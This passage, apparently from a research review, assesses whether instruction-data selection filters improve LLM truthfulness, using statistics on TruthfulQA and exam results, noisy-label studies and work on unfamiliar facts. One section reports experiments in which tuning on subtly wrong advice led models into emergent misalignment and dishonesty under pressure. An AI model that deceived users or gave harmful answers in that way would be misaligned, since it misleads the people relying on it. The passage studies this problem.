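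With 40,000 examples, the filtered version scored 49.83 and the random version 49.95. The two training sets overlap a good deal, because a random 40,000 from the pool of 100,000 would include about 16,000 of the filtered examples. Cao and colleagues give no TruthfulQA score for a model tuned on the whole pool.

Most of the rise seems to come from instruction tuning itself. Cao and colleagues also list two models that other developers made from Llama 2 7B. Vicuna, tuned on 125,000 examples, scored 50.33, and StableBeluga, tuned on 600,000, scored 50.19, so very different datasets brought the same base model to about 50. Almost any filter would therefore look good in a comparison with the untuned model.

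Platypus compares its tuned models only with the untuned ones and other models on the leaderboard. Lee and colleagues did not tune a model on the unfiltered questions or on a random subset, so their results cannot separate the effect of the filter from the effect of tuning.

### Newer results

Three newer studies have better baselines. The first, *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), measures how well a model predicts a training answer with and without a similar example in the prompt. It keeps the training examples for which the added example improves the prediction least or worsens it most. The paper applies this in-context method to Alpaca and to WizardLM, a pool whose instructions a language model had rewritten to make them harder. It tests random subsets only by win rate, so on TruthfulQA it compares the filtered data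 only with the full pool.

The second study, *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has both baselines. The researchers had a model write five answers to each instruction and, within each topic, kept the instructions whose answers differed most from one another. They selected 10,000 examples from each of three pools: WizardLM, Alpaca-GPT4 (Alpaca's instructions with new answers by GPT-4) and CoT (100,000 examples with step-by-step reasoning). The models they trained had already been instruction-tuned, and they give no scores for those models before the extra training.

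The third study is by Yang and colleagues, who used DS², the method that corrects an LLM judge's scores using similar examples. They report a free-answer score that combines truthfulness with informativeness, which is a better test than MC2. They tried a dozen selection methods, but only on the low-scoring part of their five datasets, so "full pool" in the DS² rows below means the low-scoring set.

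The table gives the TruthfulQA scores. A dash means the study reports no score for that comparison. For the in-context method, the table shows the largest subsets (15% of the pool), which gave the best results.

| Filter | Model tuned | Pool | Examples kept | Scoring | Filtered | Random, same size | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructMining | Llama 2 7B | OpenOrca sample | 10,000 | MC2 | 48.26 | 51.58 | – |
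| InstructMining | Llama 2 7B | OpenOrca sample | 40,000 | MC2 | 49.83 | 49.95 | – |
| In-context | Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 7,800 | MC2 | 42.27 | – | 40.98 |
| In-context | Llama 2 13B | Alpaca | 7,800 | MC2 | 43.28 | – | 41.49 |
| In-context | Llama 2 7B | WizardLM | 9,548 | MC2 | 48.73 | – | 46.92 |
| In-context | Llama 2 13B | WizardLM | 9,548 | MC2 | 49.58 | – | 48.19 |
| Answer divergence | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Alpaca-GPT4 | 10,000 | MC2 | 57.94 | 53.65 | 54.84 |
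| Answer divergence | Llama 3 8B Instruct | WizardLM | 10,000 | MC2 | 52.67 | 52.31 | 47.90 |
| Answer divergence | Llama 3 8B Instruct | CoT | 10,000 | MC2 | 43.94 | 40.39 | 43.29 |
| Answer divergence | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Alpaca-GPT4 | 10,000 | MC2 | 60.73 | 60.56 | 58.97 |
| Answer divergence | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | WizardLM | 10,000 | MC2 | 59.05 | 54.18 | 55.38 |
| Answer divergence | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | CoT | 10,000 | MC2 | 44.80 | 43.04 | 47.95 |
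| Answer divergence | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | Alpaca-GPT4 | 10,000 | MC2 | 43.86 | 38.43 | 44.91 |
| Answer divergence | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | WizardLM | 10,000 | MC2 | 39.53 | 39.78 | 40.19 |
| Answer divergence | Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | CoT | 10,000 | MC2 | 40.30 | 36.91 | 41.54 |
| DS² | Mistral 7B | Low-scoring set | 54,888 | free answer | 44.1 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| DS² | Llama 3.1 8B | Low-scoring set | 54,888 | free answer | 44.8 | 38.0 | 44.3 |
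| Corrected score of 3 or more | Mistral 7B | All five datasets | 131,247 | free answer | 39.2 | – | 43.1 |
| Corrected score of 3 or more | Llama 3.1 8B | All five datasets | 131,247 | free answer | 41.8 | – | 40.7 |

Filtered data beat random data in 10 of the 13 rows that have both scores, and beat the full pool in 12 of 17. But many of the differences are only a point or two, and TruthfulQA is a small test.

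### How large a difference has to be

The 817 questions in TruthfulQA are a sample of all the questions that someone might have written to catch popular misconceptions. A different 817 would give a somewhat different score. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{817}}\approx0.0175$$

At a score near 50%, one standard error is about 1.75 points, so a model with a long-run score of 50% would score between about 46.5% and 53.5% in 95% of samples of this size. MC2 gives partial credit, so its standard error is usually smaller. Li and colleagues list 5,882 TruthfulQA instances, presumably counting answer options. Options for the same question are not independent, so the relevant sample size is still the number of questions.

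If two models answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between them would be about 2.5 points, and only a gap of nearly 5 would be convincing. In practice both models answer the same questions. A hard question lowers both scores, and its difficulty largely cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is the questions on which exactly one model is right. If these make up a share $d$ of the test, and the scores differ by $\Delta$, then

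$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}}$$

Suppose only the filtered model is right on 11% of the questions and only the random-data model is right on 9%. Then $d = 0.20$, $\Delta = 0.02$, and the standard error is 1.6 points, so the two-point gap could easily be chance. If the models disagreed on 10% of the questions, the standard error would be 1.1 points, and a gap of slightly more than 2 points would be statistically significant. This calculation requires each model's result on each question, but papers usually print only totals.

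Pairing accounts for variation from the choice of questions, but not for variation between training runs. Training again on the same data with a different random seed produces a slightly different model. Yang and colleagues trained with two seeds in eight cases, and in seven of them the standard deviation of the TruthfulQA score was between 0.3 and 1.9 points, typically about 1.

In the eighth case, the standard deviation was 9.0. This was Mistral 7B tuned on the new examples that GPT-4o-mini had made by combining and rewriting low-scoring ones. Its average of 49.4 is well above the 43.7 for the original low-scoring set. But with only two runs, that standard deviation means they scored about 43 and 56, so one run did no better than the original set. With Llama 3.1 8B, the rewritten examples gave a score of 47.2, which varied less between runs, compared with 44.3 for the original set.

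If scores normally vary by 1 point between seeds and the paired standard error is 1.6 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 2.1 points. A gap then needs to be about 4 points to stand out from chance. Averaging five runs of each model would lower the required gap to about 3.3 points.

Li and colleagues describe their scores as averages of five runs, but the scores look more like those of single runs. Their tables include MBPP, a programming test with 500 problems, each worth 0.2 points, so a single run's score must be a multiple of 0.2. An average of five runs usually wouldn't be a multiple of 0.2, but all 90 of their MBPP scores are. The 4-point standard is therefore safer for their results.

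### Which differences stand out

The in-context method and the full pool differ by at most 1.8 points, well short of 4. All the differences in the table favor the filter, but Llama 2 7B did slightly worse with smaller subsets of WizardLM than with the full pool. At 10,000 examples, InstructMining scored 3.3 points below random data, also less than 4.

Answer divergence beat random data by more than 4 points in three of nine settings, and beat the full pool by more than 4 points in one. With Llama 3.1 8B, DS² beat random data by 6.8 points, but beat the pool it selected from by only 0.5. The random subset scored 6.3 points below that pool, so much of the apparent gain over random data may come from an unlucky draw or training run.

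Across Li and colleagues' nine settings, models trained on data selected by answer divergence scored an average of 2.6 points higher than models trained on random data, with a standard error of about 0.7 based on the spread among settings. They scored 0.9 points higher than models trained on the full pool, with a standard error of 0.9. Both standard errors are probably too small, because all nine settings use the same questions and share models and pools. Even so, the advantage over random data is probably real, while the advantage over the full pool may well be zero.

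The same tables include seven other selection methods, so the calculation can be repeated for each.

| Method | Average difference from random | Settings above random, of 9 | Average difference from full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following difficulty (IFD) | +3.0 | 8 | +1.2 |
| Answer divergence | +2.6 | 8 | +0.9 |
| SCAR (consistent style) | +1.6 | 6 | −0.2 |
| Superfiltering (IFD computed by a small model) | +1.6 | 7 | −0.2 |
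| MIG (quality and coverage of topics) | +1.5 | 8 | −0.3 |
| ZIP (low redundancy) | +1.3 | 7 | −0.4 |
| Longest examples within each topic | +1.1 | 7 | −0.6 |
| SelectIT (the model's own uncertainty) | −0.9 | 5 | −2.6 |

Seven of the eight methods did better than random selection on average, but only two did better than the full pool. Random subsets scored 1.7 points below the full pool on average, so most methods roughly made up for the loss from training on less data. The 1B model tuned on Alpaca-GPT4 is an extreme case, with all eight methods scoring between the random subset's 38.43 and the full pool's 44.91.

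When every method beats the same random score, that score may be low by chance. If Li and colleagues used one random subset for all their runs, averaging over seeds would not remove the effect of which examples were drawn. A stronger test would train a separate model on each of several random subsets.

IFD's lead also depends heavily on one result. With Llama 3 8B and the CoT pool, IFD scored 52.66 and random data scored 40.39. Without that result, IFD's average advantage over random data falls from 3.0 to 1.8 points.

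Answer divergence has a different weakness, since its result depends on a setting that Li and colleagues chose by looking at benchmark scores. On Alpaca-GPT4 with Llama 3 8B, they had the model write 3, 5, 7 or 10 answers to each instruction, and the TruthfulQA scores were 54.32, 57.94, 54.77 and 55.73, respectively. They adopted 5, which gave the best average over six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. With 3, 7 or 10 answers, the TruthfulQA gain over the random subset would have been 0.7 to 2.1 points instead of 4.3.

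Style may account for part of these gains, because MC2 scores depend on style as well as knowledge. Li and colleagues report that IFD selected the longest answers, averaging 317 tokens, and SelectIT the shortest, averaging 115. These methods are also at the top and bottom of the table above. The ranking of the methods in between does not closely follow answer length, so this is only weak evidence that style contributed.

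### The pool matters more than the filter

The choice of pool changes TruthfulQA scores much more than the choice of examples within it. Llama 3 8B scored 54.84 after tuning on all of Alpaca-GPT4, 47.90 after tuning on all of WizardLM and 43.29 after tuning on all of CoT, a range of 11.6 points. Qwen2.5 7B had a range of 11.0 points over the same pools. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, Llama 2 7B scored 5.9 points higher after tuning on all of WizardLM than on all of Alpaca.

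The pools differ in several respects, as LIMA and Alpaca do, so the cause is unclear. CoT, for example, consists of reasoning tasks, which have little to do with popular misconceptions. Two unfiltered pools can differ by 11 points, while filtering usually raises the score by 0 to 3.

### High quality scores with lower truthfulness

Yang and colleagues' comparison of high- and low-scoring data is the most direct test of whether "quality" and truthfulness go together. Training on the high-scoring data gave much better results on MMLU, but training on the low-scoring data gave better results on TruthfulQA for both models. Mistral 7B scored 43.7 with the low-scoring data and 39.2 with the high-scoring data, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 44.3 and 41.8.

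The 4.5-point difference for Mistral just exceeds the 4-point standard, but the 2.5-point difference for Llama does not. Each score comes from one run, so this is weak evidence that high-scoring data makes models less truthful, but stronger evidence that it does not make them much more truthful. GPT-4o-mini had scored the examples for rarity, complexity and informativeness. A model trained on detailed answers about unusual subjects may learn to make more claims, which would give it more chances to be wrong. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two sets may also differ in their mix of tasks.

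In the same study, results for individual methods were inconsistent between models. Yang and colleagues tested a version of DEITA, which selects for quality, complexity and variety, using their own corrected scores. Of the twelve methods that select existing examples, this version gave the lowest TruthfulQA score with Mistral (36.6) and the highest with Llama (46.8). Both models were trained on the same selected examples, so the result reflects the model or the training run at least as much as the data.

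Some methods in the study write new examples instead of selecting old ones, and their scores vary even more. MathFusion, a technique designed for combining mathematics problems, scored exactly 58.2 with both models, over 8 points above any other average in the study. Self-Instruct, which has a language model generate new tasks, scored 43.8 with Mistral and 18.3 with Llama. With scores this extreme, the answers themselves need to be examined because, for example, a model that mostly gives short, safe statements could do very well on this test and still be a poor source of facts.

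### Exams of factual knowledge

Some recent selection studies leave out TruthfulQA and report exam results instead, which measure truthfulness only indirectly. *Neuron-Aware Data Selection in Instruction Tuning for Large Language Models* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses MMLU as its main test of "factual knowledge". Its method, NAIT, records which of a model's internal units respond to a set of sample tasks, then keeps the training examples that produce a similar pattern. The researchers tuned Llama 2 7B on 10% of Alpaca-GPT4.

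| Training data | MMLU | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Full pool | 46.87 | 21.89 |
| Random 10% | 47.14 | 21.43 |
| NAIT, guided by five kinds of task | 46.83 | 23.29 |
| NAIT, guided by MMLU questions | 47.81 | 23.61 |
| SelectIT | 47.90 | 22.86 |
| AlpaGasus | 43.21 | 21.96 |

MMLU has 14,042 test questions, so one standard error is about 0.4 points. The scores for NAIT with general guidance, the random subset and the full pool are still too close to tell apart. AlpaGasus scored 3.9 points below the random subset, although it had beaten random data on MMLU in the original experiments. The new result comes from a different pool and base model, but it provides no evidence that rating examples for "accuracy" preserves factual knowledge.

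*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* reports much larger effects in medicine. Its method favors training examples that, when placed in a prompt, help the model predict the answers to related requests. The researchers tuned two models on 30% of MedQuAD, a set of medical questions and answers, and tested them on three medical exams.

| Model and exam | Selected 30% | Random 30% | Full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
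| Llama 3.1 8B, MedMCQA | 39.63 | 32.32 | 40.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MedQA | 46.03 | 29.53 | 44.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical part of MMLU | 65.33 | 45.67 | 71.33 |
| Mistral 7B, MedMCQA | 37.05 | 33.11 | 36.55 |
| Mistral 7B, MedQA | 39.54 | 37.00 | 34.32 |
| Mistral 7B, medical part of MMLU | 50.00 | 36.00 | 51.67 |

The selected data beat the random data every time, by as much as 19.7 points, but beat the full pool in only three of six comparisons. The random results are surprisingly poor. Llama scored 25.7 points lower on the medical part of MMLU when trained on a random 30% of the data than when trained on all of it, which is hard to explain because most of its medical knowledge comes from pretraining. The model may have learned to answer in a form that the scoring program handled badly, or the run may have gone wrong in some other way. Repeating the experiment with several random subsets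 would help settle this.

### The case for random selection

In a 2024 paper, *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale: Random Selection Is Almost All You Need*, Xia and colleagues questioned the value of data selection. They noted that researchers had mostly developed selection methods on small pools, and they tested several of the methods on two pools of about a million examples each. All the methods they chose score the data with the model itself rather than a stronger one. Almost none clearly beat random selection. Xia and colleagues concluded that variety matters more than quality scores at this scale, and that selecting long examples is a fairly reliable alternative that takes little computation.

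Later studies partly support them. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on a random tenth of Alpaca-GPT4 averaged 35.69 over nine benchmarks, slightly higher than the 35.18 from data selected by AlpaGasus. Training on the full pool gave 36.03.

Li and colleagues' baselines included Xia and colleagues' alternative, which selects the longest examples within each topic. With the two larger models, this method beat random selection on the average of six benchmarks in four of six settings. Selecting by answer divergence beat random selection in all six, by 2.3 to 6.5 points. This is serious counterevidence, but only for small pools, since Li and colleagues' largest pool had 100,000 examples. A filter that selects 10,000 examples from a million must find the best 1%, where small scoring errors matter more.

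Jiang and colleagues found that models tuned on random subsets of Alpaca always lost to a model tuned on the full dataset, while models tuned on the subsets the researchers selected beat it. GPT-4 judged the answers, so the results show which ones it preferred.

Another way to test the scores is to train on the examples that a method ranks lowest, which should do as well as a random sample if the scores carry no information. In Chen and colleagues' test, the lowest-ranked tenth of the pool gave an average of 28.27 over five benchmarks, compared with 34.04 for a random tenth and 35.18 for the highest-ranked tenth. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with Llama 3 8B, where the lowest-ranked 10,000 examples averaged 37.93, random data 46.06 and the highest-ranked examples 50.85. The scores clearly identify bad training data. But in Chen and colleagues' test, avoiding the worst examples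 mattered far more than finding the best, and a random sample already contains relatively few of the worst.

The ranking of methods varies between studies. SelectIT, which scores examples by the model's uncertainty, beat random selection from Alpaca-GPT4 by 1.5 points on average in Chen and colleagues' tests, but lost to it by 0.7 points in Li and colleagues' tests with Llama 3 8B. The two teams used different models and benchmarks, so a developer with a third model would have little basis for predicting whether SelectIT would beat random selection.

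## Experiments that vary whether training answers are true and whether the model knows them

Quality filters change several properties of a training set at once, so some researchers have built training sets that differ in only one. Some experiments replace true answers with false ones in known proportions. Others keep every answer true and vary how many of the facts the base model had already learned.

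### Wrong answers in known proportions

In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), Li and Sen damaged training data in three ways. They created wrong answers by flipping a review's label between positive and negative, giving a question about a passage the answer to some other question, or replacing a French translation with an unrelated sentence. They imitated typing errors by altering single characters in about 10% of the input's words. They imitated bad grammar by adding mistakes such as "a apple" to the input. They applied each kind of damage to 20, 30 or 40% of the training examples.

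The table gives the preprint's results for two of the models. The scores are accuracy for reviews, overlap with the correct answer for questions, and overlap with a reference version for translations.

| Task and model | Undamaged data | Wrong answers, 20% | Wrong answers, 30% | Wrong answers, 40% | Typing errors, 40% | Grammar errors, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Qwen2 0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
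| Reviews, Llama 2 7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, Qwen2 0.5B | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama 2 7B | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation, Qwen2 0.5B | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Translation, Llama 2 7B | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

At 40%, wrong answers did the most harm in every row. Typing and grammar errors changed scores by less than 3 points and sometimes raised them. Some results are erratic. Llama 2 did far worse on questions after training with 30% wrong answers than with 40%, probably because of a bad training run. Li and Sen wrote in the preprint that wrong labels "consistently" did the most harm, but changed this to "generally" in the published version, which covers five models and four tasks.

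Li and Sen put the typing and grammar errors in the requests, which instruction tuning does not usually train a model to reproduce, so their results don't show that bad writing in training answers is harmless. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) also shows small effects from faulty requests. A 7B Qwen model scored 67.0 on a set of reasoning tasks after tuning with noise at the 50% setting, and 66.8 after tuning on clean requests. When the test requests were fully garbled, the noisy training raised the score from 50.6 to 54.8 if the model reasoned step by step, and lowered it slightly, from 43.2 to 41.9, if it answered directly.

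Training on a larger share of wrong answers does more damage. In *RobustFT* (2024), one model averaged 80.1 over five tests before tuning, and 76.0, 59.5 and 45.7 after tuning on data with 30, 50 and 70% faulty answers respectively. On one of the tests, though, the model did better after tuning with 30% faulty answers than before tuning, so mostly correct data can still teach a task. The model did worse when it picked its own training examples than when it trained on all of them, which suggests that it was poor at spotting the faulty answers.

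All these scores measure the task the model was trained on, so they don't show whether training on false answers about one subject makes a model less truthful about others.

### Wrong advice and other topics

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers about health, finance, law or programming, of which 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% were correct. For health, finance and law, they made separate sets with obvious errors and with subtle ones. A language model judged the tuned models' answers to 100 new questions in each field. In these three fields, performance rose steeply between 10 and 25% correct data and then leveled off. On a separate test of harmful and deceptive behavior, the tuned models did noticeably worse only when more than 75% of the training answers were wrong, and faulty programming answers did not have this effect.

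Ouyang and colleagues contradict themselves about smaller amounts of wrong data. In their abstract, they report that 10 to 25% wrong data dramatically damages performance, but in their results section they call the effects of the same amounts insignificant. Their graphs don't resolve this, because the point marked "100% correct" is the original GPT-4o with no extra tuning. Without a model tuned on 6,000 correct answers for comparison, any gap between the original and the 90%-correct model could come from the tuning itself rather than the wrong answers.

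*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) shows more clearly that the harm can spread. Researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 requests in each of several fields, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Tuning on wrong answers from any of these fields led to "emergent misalignment", which means harmful or deceptive answers to questions outside the training field. The obvious errors were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The subtle errors, which filters most easily miss, led to slightly more misalignment than the obvious ones.

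*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes the same effect in the open model OLMo 3 7B. Before tuning, more than 95% of the model's answers were acceptable. After tuning on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, it gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time. The version trained on bad career advice did worst on questions about safety and harm, but it also gave misaligned answers about its own worldview and about everyday relationships.

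No ordinary pool consists entirely of wrong advice, so mixtures are more informative. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) mixed bad medical answers into Dolly and the cleaned version of Alpaca, then measured honesty with MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure to lie still states what it otherwise accepts as true. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports very similar experiments, in which substantial dishonesty appeared when bad samples made up only 1 to 5% of the data. Reducing the share from 50% improved honesty only marginally. If the same is true of ordinary errors, a filter that catches most false answers but misses a few percent may achieve little.

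There are reasons to doubt that it is. Harmful medical advice suggests a careless or malicious author, unlike a wrong average or date, and the errors that reviewers found in Alpaca were mostly of the more mundane kind. MASK also does not measure truthfulness, because a model can sincerely repeat a myth.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) uses twenty training datasets of false statements, covering four subjects at five levels of wrongness. The researchers passed the statements through the base model Qwen2.5 7B before any tuning and measured how closely its internal activity matched patterns that correspond to traits such as dishonesty and overconfidence. Within a subject, the dishonesty reading tended to rise with the level of wrongness (a median rank correlation of 0.80). Across all twenty datasets, however, it had almost no correlation with how misaligned the tuned models became (0.05). The overconfidence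 reading correlated more strongly (0.55). A developer could use such readings to rank data within one subject but not to set a single cutoff for all subjects. The readings presumably also work best for falsehoods that contradict something the base model has learned.

The best direct support for the surveys' claim comes from *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023). Researchers tuned models on questions from TruthfulQA, using true answers in one condition and false answers in the other. The resulting difference in truthfulness carried over to topics missing from the training data, and few examples were needed to produce it. The topics had no facts in common, so the models must have learned something general. The paper's explanation is that they learned to write like a truthful or an untruthful kind of author. This shows that false answers can reduce truthfulness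 in general, but the experiment compares all true answers with all false ones, while a filter usually changes the share of false answers by a few percentage points.

### Why a true answer can teach a model to guess

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a different cause of hallucination in a 2023 talk summarized by The Decoder. Supervised fine-tuning is a form of behavior cloning, in which a model learns to copy what an expert does. Suppose the training data answers the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with "Sci-Fi". If the base model learned this in pretraining, the example teaches it to give answers it knows. Suppose another example asks for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the base model has never come across the answer, "Solo". That answer is just as correct, but this example trains the model to name a film without knowing which one is right.

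The expert was confident because the expert knew. The model can copy the confident wording but not the knowledge behind it. Leo Gao had made a similar argument in 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, and expressed it with a standard formula:

$$P(x)=\sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h)$$

Here $x$ is the expert's answer and $h$ is the information the expert has and the model lacks. The best the model can do is answer as though it had picked a value of $h$ at random, weighted by how likely each value seems, and was certain of it.

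Suppose a training set gives the correct birth years of many obscure botanists, and the years are spread evenly over two decades. Unless it memorizes the list, a base model that knows nothing about these people gets the lowest average loss by giving each of the 20 years a probability of 0.05. Its loss on the year is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. Giving some probability to "I don't know" would raise the loss, since no training answer contains those words. When someone asks about a new botanist, the model names a year in the same tone it uses to say that Fleming discovered penicillin, and is right about one time in 20.

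Schulman predicted that this would also happen when a stronger model writes the training answers, as with Alpaca, because a small model that copies ChatGPT's answers has learned fewer facts than ChatGPT. Gao pointed out that a model can also know more than the person it copies, in which case it learns to hide what it knows.

### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument with training data in which every answer was correct. They used short factual questions based on Wikidata, a public database, and a mid-sized version of Google's PaLM 2 as the base model. To find out what the model already knew, they prompted it with each question ten times, each time with a different set of four solved examples. For each prompt they recorded one answer built from the most probable token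 at each step, and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They then sorted the questions into four categories based on the 170 answers to each.

| Category | The most probable answers | The sampled answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | always right | – | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | sometimes right | – | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
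| WeaklyKnown | never right | sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | never right | never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The team then built training sets of the same size and varied the share of Unknown examples from none to all. The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so the model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining. They trained each model for 50 passes through the data, by which point it could reproduce every training answer. They also recorded its results at the pass where accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, which is where early stopping would have ended training. This was usually between the fifth and tenth pass.

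The more Unknown examples a training set contained, the lower the accuracy on the test, however long the training lasted. The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others, so at the early-stopping point it could reproduce most of the Known answers but few of the Unknown ones. Accuracy fell as it learned the rest. A linear regression on the results after each pass gave

$$\text{Accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

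where $|D|$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples that the model has learned. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation. Take a training set that is half Known and half Unknown. Once the model has learned all the Known examples and a tenth of the Unknown ones, the predicted accuracy is 36.9 + 3.65 − 0.42, or about 40.1%. When it has learned them all, the prediction is 36.4%. Measured accuracy for this mixture was somewhat higher at both points but fell by a similar amount, from 43.0 to 38.8%.

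Learning Unknown examples also lowered accuracy on seven types of question that Gekhman and colleagues had kept out of training, such as who founded a given company. The effect was about a third as large as on the question types used in training (a coefficient of −3.0).

Next, they removed the Unknown examples and trained again on the rest. With early stopping, this made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, the models trained without Unknown examples had lost very little accuracy, while those trained with them had lost a good deal. In this setting, therefore, filtering out unknown facts and stopping early prevent much of the same harm.

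The team also trained a separate model on each category, with 6,142 examples each time.

| Training examples | All test questions, early stopping | All test questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
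| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

After 50 epochs of training only on true but unfamiliar answers, the model got 44% of the HighlyKnown questions wrong, all of which the base model had reliably answered correctly. A filter for correctness would not have removed any of those training examples.

The best training set was MaybeKnown, made up of facts that the model recalls only some of the time. These facts, unlike ones it already recalls perfectly, seem to teach it to retrieve shaky knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues see this as qualifying LIMA's Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. Most knowledge does come from pretraining, but tuning does more than set a format, because the choice of training facts affects how well a model can use that knowledge.

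Finally, they kept the Unknown questions in the half-and-half training set but changed every Unknown answer to "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, so it got 36% of all questions right and 22% wrong. The model trained on the true answers got 43% right and 57% wrong. Further training hardly changed the accuracy of the "I don't know" model.

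Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. They used one base model, with answers a few words long and no ordinary instruction data. Their fifty passes over the training data are also many more than most developers use. Some answers marked wrong were paraphrases of the correct answer or differed from it only in precision, but in a sample of 100 answers marked wrong, 90 were actually wrong.

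### What models say about unfamiliar subjects

In Gekhman and colleagues' test, a model that never learned a fact will get the question wrong whether or not it bluffs, unless it has learned to decline. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) examined how such a model answers. They hypothesized that during tuning it learns a "blind guess", the answer with the lowest average loss over all the unfamiliar training examples, and gives it whenever a question is unfamiliar. The even spread over 20 birth years is a guess of this kind.

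They tested this on Llama 2 7B with questions from the MMLU exam. In one training set, the correct options were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, this was true only of the familiar questions, and the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. Both resulting models favored the correct option on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the unfamiliar training examples determined how each model guessed, so the first model's probabilities approached an even spread over the four letters and the second model's approached half B and half C.

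A second experiment used TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, with three versions of the training answers:

- the true answer to every question;
- the true answer to familiar questions and "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones;
- the same number of "I don't know" answers as in the second version, but attached to questions at random.

As the test questions became less familiar, the model trained on true answers alone gave more wrong answers, while the model trained on the second version increasingly replied that it didn't know. The model trained on the random version declined familiar and unfamiliar questions about equally often, so it had learned to decline but not when. A dataset therefore needs "I don't know" answers for the right questions, and which questions those are depends on the base model.

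Long answers show the same tendency. Kang and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B on plot summaries and asked it for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, a puppet series. It replied that Sam is a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. Its training summaries described characters and settings in detail, and the model supplied similar details. Kang and colleagues note in their conclusion that many real questions are partly familiar to the model, and that their account does not yet cover those well.

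### FLAME: more factual training answers, less factual models

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared sources of training answers. In a pilot study, the researchers had Llama 2 7B write two sets of biographies of 500 people, one from memory and one with the help of retrieved documents. They tuned one copy of the model on each set. They then had both copies write biographies of 183 other people and measured FActScore, the share of claims that a reference source supports.

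| Model | FActScore | True claims per biography | False claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model, with retrieved documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Tuned on answers written from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Tuned on answers written with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |

Answers written with documents were much more accurate than those written from memory, but the model tuned on them was slightly less accurate. The gap of 2.2 points is small for 183 biographies, and Lin and colleagues give no margin of error. The effect was much larger in a further experiment with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor one answer in a pair over the other. FActScore fell to 23.5, with 34.9 false claims per biography, when the retrieval-based biographies were the preferred answers and those written from memory were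 the rejected ones. It rose to 41.6 when both answers in each pair came from the model's own memory and the one with the higher FActScore was preferred.

In the main experiment, Lin and colleagues tuned versions of Llama 2 70B on 3,200 requests from OpenAssistant. One version used answers written by volunteers, and another used answers the base model had written after seeing five examples. A third version, called factuality-aware fine-tuning, used the model's own answers for requests that call for facts and the volunteers' answers for everything else. The table gives FActScore on biographies and on two sets of factual requests, one drawn from AlpacaEval and the other called FAVA.

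| Training answers | Biographies | AlpacaEval facts | FAVA | True and false claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model with five examples) | 53.1 | – | – | 15.3 and 13.5 |
| Written by people | 44.7 | 38.6 | 54.4 | 21.1 and 26.8 |
| Written by the base model | 48.5 | 42.0 | 53.3 | 19.6 and 20.6 |
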